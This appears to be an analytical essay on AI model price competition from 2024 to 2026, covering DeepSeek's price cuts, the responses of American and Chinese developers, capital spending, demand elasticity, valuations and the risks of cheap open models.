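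So far, leads have tended to shrink. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a new model puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, the gap closes by roughly 40% to 50% a year. That estimate comes from a period when people still did much of the research, so it doesn't rule out what Amodei described.

A developer that expects AI-led research to produce valuable results can keep its strongest model for its own researchers. Competitors' prices then have little effect on the value of its lead, although the developer still has to pay for its chips and may need customers for its older models to do so.

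## How other developers responded to low prices, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek startled the industry with low prices three times: with its V2 model in May 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the V4 models in spring 2026. Each time, competitors cut some of their prices, kept releasing stronger models and invested more. Cheap models did not stop the race to build more capable ones, but we can't tell from these episodes whether they sped it up or slowed it down. Every large developer faced the same low prices at the same time, so there is no unaffected group to show what competitors would have done without DeepSeek. Chips, software and demand were also changing quickly.

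### V2 and the Chinese price war of 2024

DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (14 cents) per million input tokens for V2, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level model five days later. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its best model, and the other large Chinese companies followed. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

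Liang told an interviewer that summer that the reaction had surprised him. He said DeepSeek had set its prices by working out its costs and adding a small profit, while the big companies had much higher costs and were selling at a loss to win users. He had no access to their accounts, but those companies could certainly afford to lose money on tokens, which were a tiny part of their sales.

Alibaba and Tencent kept developing models during the price war. Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 in September. Tencent more than tripled its capital spending that year, to about 77 billion yuan. These companies paid for AI research with revenue from advertising, games and shopping, so low token prices had little effect on their research budgets.

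### R1 and the American response in 2025

DeepSeek's R1 performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's model for problems that need long reasoning, and cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, 11 days after R1. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens, 63% less than the small model it replaced. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, before R1 came out, so R1 could have affected only its price and release date. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of the larger o3 by 80%, though in February it had launched GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, at $150 per million output tokens.

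Anthropic kept its prices the same. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud and found that the most popular closed models usually kept the same price while they were on sale. A new version, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, tended to cost the same as the one before it. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programmers.

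Investors' fears about chips turned out to be wrong, at least in 2025. By early February, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced plans to spend roughly $320 billion that year, and they spent about $410 billion, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The increase suggests that R1 did not persuade them to spend less. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek caused anyone to spend more, because Microsoft had announced its plan before R1 came out and large data centres take years to arrange.

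### V4 and the price cuts of 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and cut the price of the larger version by 75% in May. Vercel, an American company that routes requests from software to different models, reports in *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) that DeepSeek's share of the tokens it handled rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, while DeepSeek's share of spending stayed near 1%.

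Chinese developers were soon in another price war. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that companies offered discounts to gain market share, and that analysts expected further cuts as the models became more alike. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, cut prices by up to 99%.

American customers had begun to switch by June. 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, cites Lindy, an AI assistant start-up. Lindy's founder said that V4 handled email and calendars about as well as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet model at a tenth of the cost. Another start-up had moved about 90% of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to cheaper models. Sam Altman admitted at an internal event that cost had suddenly become a serious problem, and OpenAI was considering large price cuts.

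It made them from the end of July. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists most of the changes below, which are prices per million output tokens:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, small | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, mid-range | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, large | $30.00 | $20.00 |
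| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $20.00 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $10.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $25.00 (Opus 5) | $20.00 |

Anthropic also abandoned a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes that decision and OpenAI's July cuts to Chinese competition.

Output prices understate how much cheaper programming agents have become, because most of an agent's cost comes from cached tokens. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its strongest model at the time, it kept the output price at $50 but cut the price of cached tokens by 75%. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use for coding.

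OpenAI gave a different reason for its July price cuts, saying in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it was passing on savings from greater efficiency. Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which reduced the cost of serving Sol by 20%, and had designed experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. If both gains applied in full to Luna, they would lower its costs by about 30%, far less than the 80% price cut. The new price of $1.20 would then cover Luna's costs only if they had been below about $1.70 when the price was $6, a gross margin of more than 70%. Otherwise, OpenAI either had made other large savings or was selling Luna at a loss.

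Competition is the more likely reason for the size and timing of the cut. OpenAI lowered the price only three weeks after GPT-5.6's launch, while developers normally wait months (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. The September cuts look more like a contest between the two leading American developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic released their cheaper models on the same day. xAI had launched a model the day before whose main attraction was its price, and Mills reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (2026) that the model lost much of its advantage within 24 hours.

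### Higher prices for the strongest models

Not every developer responded by cutting prices. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at $15 per million output tokens, 17 times V4-Pro's price at the time. After OpenAI's July cuts, K3 also cost more than Terra. Customers still bought it, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launch because it had run out of computing capacity.

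Moonshot published K3's parameters, which would normally let other hosts undercut Moonshot's price. But K3's licence restricts large cloud companies from selling the model as a service, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). Smaller organisations can run the model themselves.

OpenAI raised its highest price while cutting the others. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, cost $50, 2.5 times the price of Sol, according to OODA Loop. Wallstreetcn reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought leading developers were charging more for new models partly to reassure investors about profits.

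Huxiu had argued in August that cheap models would hurt mid-priced ones first, because customers would still pay for the best model on difficult work. OpenAI's first cuts fit this prediction well, since they applied to Luna and Terra but not Sol. However, Sol's price fell three weeks later, and even the premium on Astra was short-lived. On 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at $10, and Woolf found it comparable to Astra in use. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

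In 2026, a developer could still charge a high price for the best model, but for weeks rather than years. OpenAI needed a better Astra to keep charging $50, and it released one in November. This is what to expect from a developer that depends on a short lead and has large bills.

### Capital spending

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Their combined total of up to $740 billion is 80% more than they spent in 2025.

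In July, Kimi K3 had made investors less confident in this kind of spending. Fortune reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value because the model raised doubts about whether American companies could keep their lead simply by outspending Chinese ones. Amodei had not expected a Chinese model that good for at least another six months. The four companies still kept their budgets very large.

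Companies have to order chips and electricity long before they can use them, so the 2026 total partly reflects decisions made before V4. The total also covers far more than frontier research. Data centres that serve cheap tokens count as capital spending, just like those that train frontier models, and popular cheap models need a lot of chips. The total could therefore keep rising even if developers spent less on research, although Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show no sign of such a cut.

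### Did low profits thin the field?

Liang expected ordinary profits to drive companies out. In 2024 he predicted that two or three of China's six other large-model start-ups would survive. He was partly right, since one of the six, 01.AI, gave up training very large models in early 2025. But Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were still competing two years after the first price war. MiniMax's annual recurring revenue passed $800 million in August 2026, according to Wallstreetcn.

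The field grew worldwide. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 developers with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most newcomers published open models, while the number of closed developers hardly changed. The number of hosts rose from 27 to 90.

The Jefferies report of September 2026 also found that four of the 14 highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis list had been added that month. One came from Sapiens AI of Singapore, which had raised about $20 million in total, and another from Motif Technologies of South Korea, which had raised $16.6 million in its latest round. The other two came from a university in the United Arab Emirates and from Apodex, a Californian company with researchers in Singapore. Apodex charged about 30 cents per million tokens, among the lowest prices on the list.

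Jefferies attributed much of this to distillation. A developer distilling a stronger model has to buy a great many tokens from it, so low prices make distillation cheaper. The price war may have reduced both the profit from a good model and the cost of making one.

A model could rank in the top 14 without being at the frontier, and the fourteenth-ranked model posed little threat to OpenAI or Anthropic on difficult work. The Jefferies analysts also saw a widening gap between the cost of entering the market and the cost of building the best models. Low profits might still reduce the number of developers at the very top, where each new model is so expensive, and Jefferies expects mergers and partnerships. Xinhua reports that some in the industry think OpenAI cut its prices to put pressure on rivals that rent their computing power and don't yet make money.

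By autumn 2026, Liang's prediction had failed outside China and come only partly true inside it. The surviving companies were no less ambitious than before. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that most Chinese developers of open models want to build the best intelligence they can, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they publish their models mainly to get users, attention and feedback.

### Does demand respond to price?

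Liang told investors that customers would use about as many tokens if DeepSeek doubled its price. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. If doubling the price reduced use by 5%, the elasticity would be about −0.07. At an elasticity of −1, a price change leaves revenue the same, because the change in use cancels it out.

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand of −1.11 by comparing hosts that sell the same open model on the same day, so that differences in model quality could not affect the result. At that elasticity, a host that doubled its price would lose 54% of its tokens and about 7% of its revenue. Some of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which can pick a cheap host for the customer.

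That estimate is for a single host. Its customers can easily buy the same tokens elsewhere, so those who leave keep using AI. The whole market must therefore respond less to price, and the paper concludes that lower prices do not increase total spending in the short run. They might increase it over several years, since companies need time to find uses for cheap AI.

Liang's claim is thus plausible for AI use in general and doubtful for DeepSeek, whose customers could have moved to other hosts.

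Usage data from 2026 are harder to interpret than they look. Vercel published these changes from one month to the next:

| Month in 2026 | Average price per token | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Up almost 20% | Up 20% | Up 43% |
| June | Roughly flat | Up 29% | Up 27% |
| July | Down 13.6% | Up about 59% | Up 37% |

The July token figure can be calculated from the other two, which come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Tokens grew fastest in the month when the price fell, as expected if customers respond to price. But they also grew by a fifth when the price rose, so something else was driving much of the growth. Several popular new models also came out in July.

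The average price also depends on which models people choose. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June open models processed 29% of tokens but received less than 4% of spending, so the average closed token cost about ten times as much as the average open one. If customers move work to DeepSeek, the average price falls even if no developer cuts its prices. The lower average is then a result of their choices rather than the cause. A similar shift seems to have happened within OpenAI's own range. Peterson (2026) notes in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that OpenAI's tokens on Vercel nearly doubled between June and July, while their value at published prices rose by only about 15%. OpenAI's large price cut came on 30 July, too late to explain most of that gap.

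The price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to 68 cents, according to Fortune, which cited data from Ramp, a company that handles businesses' spending. Those businesses would have had to use about 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. The top 1% of spenders, who provide around 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Frontier models' share of usage on Ramp also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

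Vercel's customers, who build software on top of the models, did the opposite. By October they were paying 43% of April's price per token, yet Woolf reports that their total spending was still rising, so they must have been using more than twice as many tokens as in April. The Vercel and Ramp figures can both be right, because a software company whose product runs on AI has more reason to expand its use than an employer trying to control a bill. Neither group's figures show that low prices alone increase total spending.

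### Will cheap models starve frontier research?

*AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), an essay first published by Vox, argues that low-price competitors could turn frontier AI into a low-margin business. Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each on the assumptions that the market for very capable AI would be vast and that the cost of competing would keep most rivals out. In June and July 2026, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba all released models that came close to the American ones for much less money. The first assumption may still hold, but the second doesn't if cheaper companies can match each advance within months.

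Peterson's calculations show how much the valuations depend on the second assumption. To justify their valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need annual revenue of $2.79 trillion after ten years, if investors want a return of 15% a year and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash. With a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, $733 billion would be enough. In the first case, about three-quarters of the value comes from cash earned after the tenth year. If investors halved their estimate of those later earnings, OpenAI alone would need revenue of $2.17 trillion in the tenth year instead of $1.32 trillion. A low-price competitor could therefore reduce the money available for research well before it took many customers, by making investors doubt that a lead would last.

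Investors had not reached that conclusion by the autumn of 2026. After two months of price cuts, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and some investors expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion or more when it went public. Developers can spend the money they raise even if investors turn out to be wrong.

The opposing view is that cheap models enlarge the market. Mills cites a Citadel Securities report that falling prices were increasing both usage and total spending, and Morgan Stanley's view that Chinese competition would raise demand for computing by bringing in customers who could not afford AI before. Both firms have clients with large investments in AI, and the Ramp data suggest the opposite for the biggest spenders. Yet usage was certainly growing, and much of the new demand was for work that people would not have paid $25 per million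 tokens for.

A larger market doesn't necessarily mean more money for frontier research. If customers spend twice as much but most of the increase goes to hosts, chip makers and cloud companies, the leading developers gain little. The average price paid on OpenRouter is a better guide to what customers want. Demirer and colleagues found that it stayed roughly level through 2025, although the price of any given level of ability fell steeply. Customers kept moving to better models as the old ones got cheaper, which rewards developers for building better models.

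Thomaaas (2026), in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, suggests that the outcome depends on whether progress slows. If it does, customers can switch easily, distillation closes the gaps between models, and developers compete on price. If it doesn't, the best model remains worth paying extra for. On this view, a price war would reduce research funding mainly after research had already begun to slow.

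### Spreading risky capability

Cheap models also give more people access to advanced abilities, particularly when developers publish the parameters. *Moonshot's Red Queen* explains how this affects a developer that wants to hold back a risky model. When open models were at least six months behind, the developer of a closed model with strong hacking skills could give it only to defenders for two months, so that they could find and fix security holes before anyone else had a similar model.

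According to the essay, the gap may now be closer to five months, measured from when a leading developer finishes a model's initial training. If the developer then spent three months refining and testing the model and restricted access for another two, an open equivalent would come out just as the original went on general sale.

When the gap between leader and follower starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A follower that distils the leader's model can't start until it has access to it, so delaying the release also delays the copy. But if the follower can match the model independently, it will do so on the same date whatever the leader does. The leader then loses sales by waiting, and the delay gives the world less extra time. Defenders would still gain from the two months of early access, but the developer would find it harder to justify a longer wait to its investors.

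Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open models "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American. OpenAI loses sales to open models, so his opinion is not neutral. The danger he describes comes from publishing the models and would remain if they were expensive. Low prices add to the danger because attackers can afford to run an AI agent thousands of times until an attack works.

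### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He attributed the delay to the need to improve security and alignment, not to prices. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had little to gain financially from the delay, though the announcement followed months of price cuts and a sharp slowdown in the company's growth, which might suggest a financial motive. The company had purchase commitments and relied on new models, and cheap competitors made waiting riskier for its sales.

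The delay is small. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the pause, which the AI Futures Project estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
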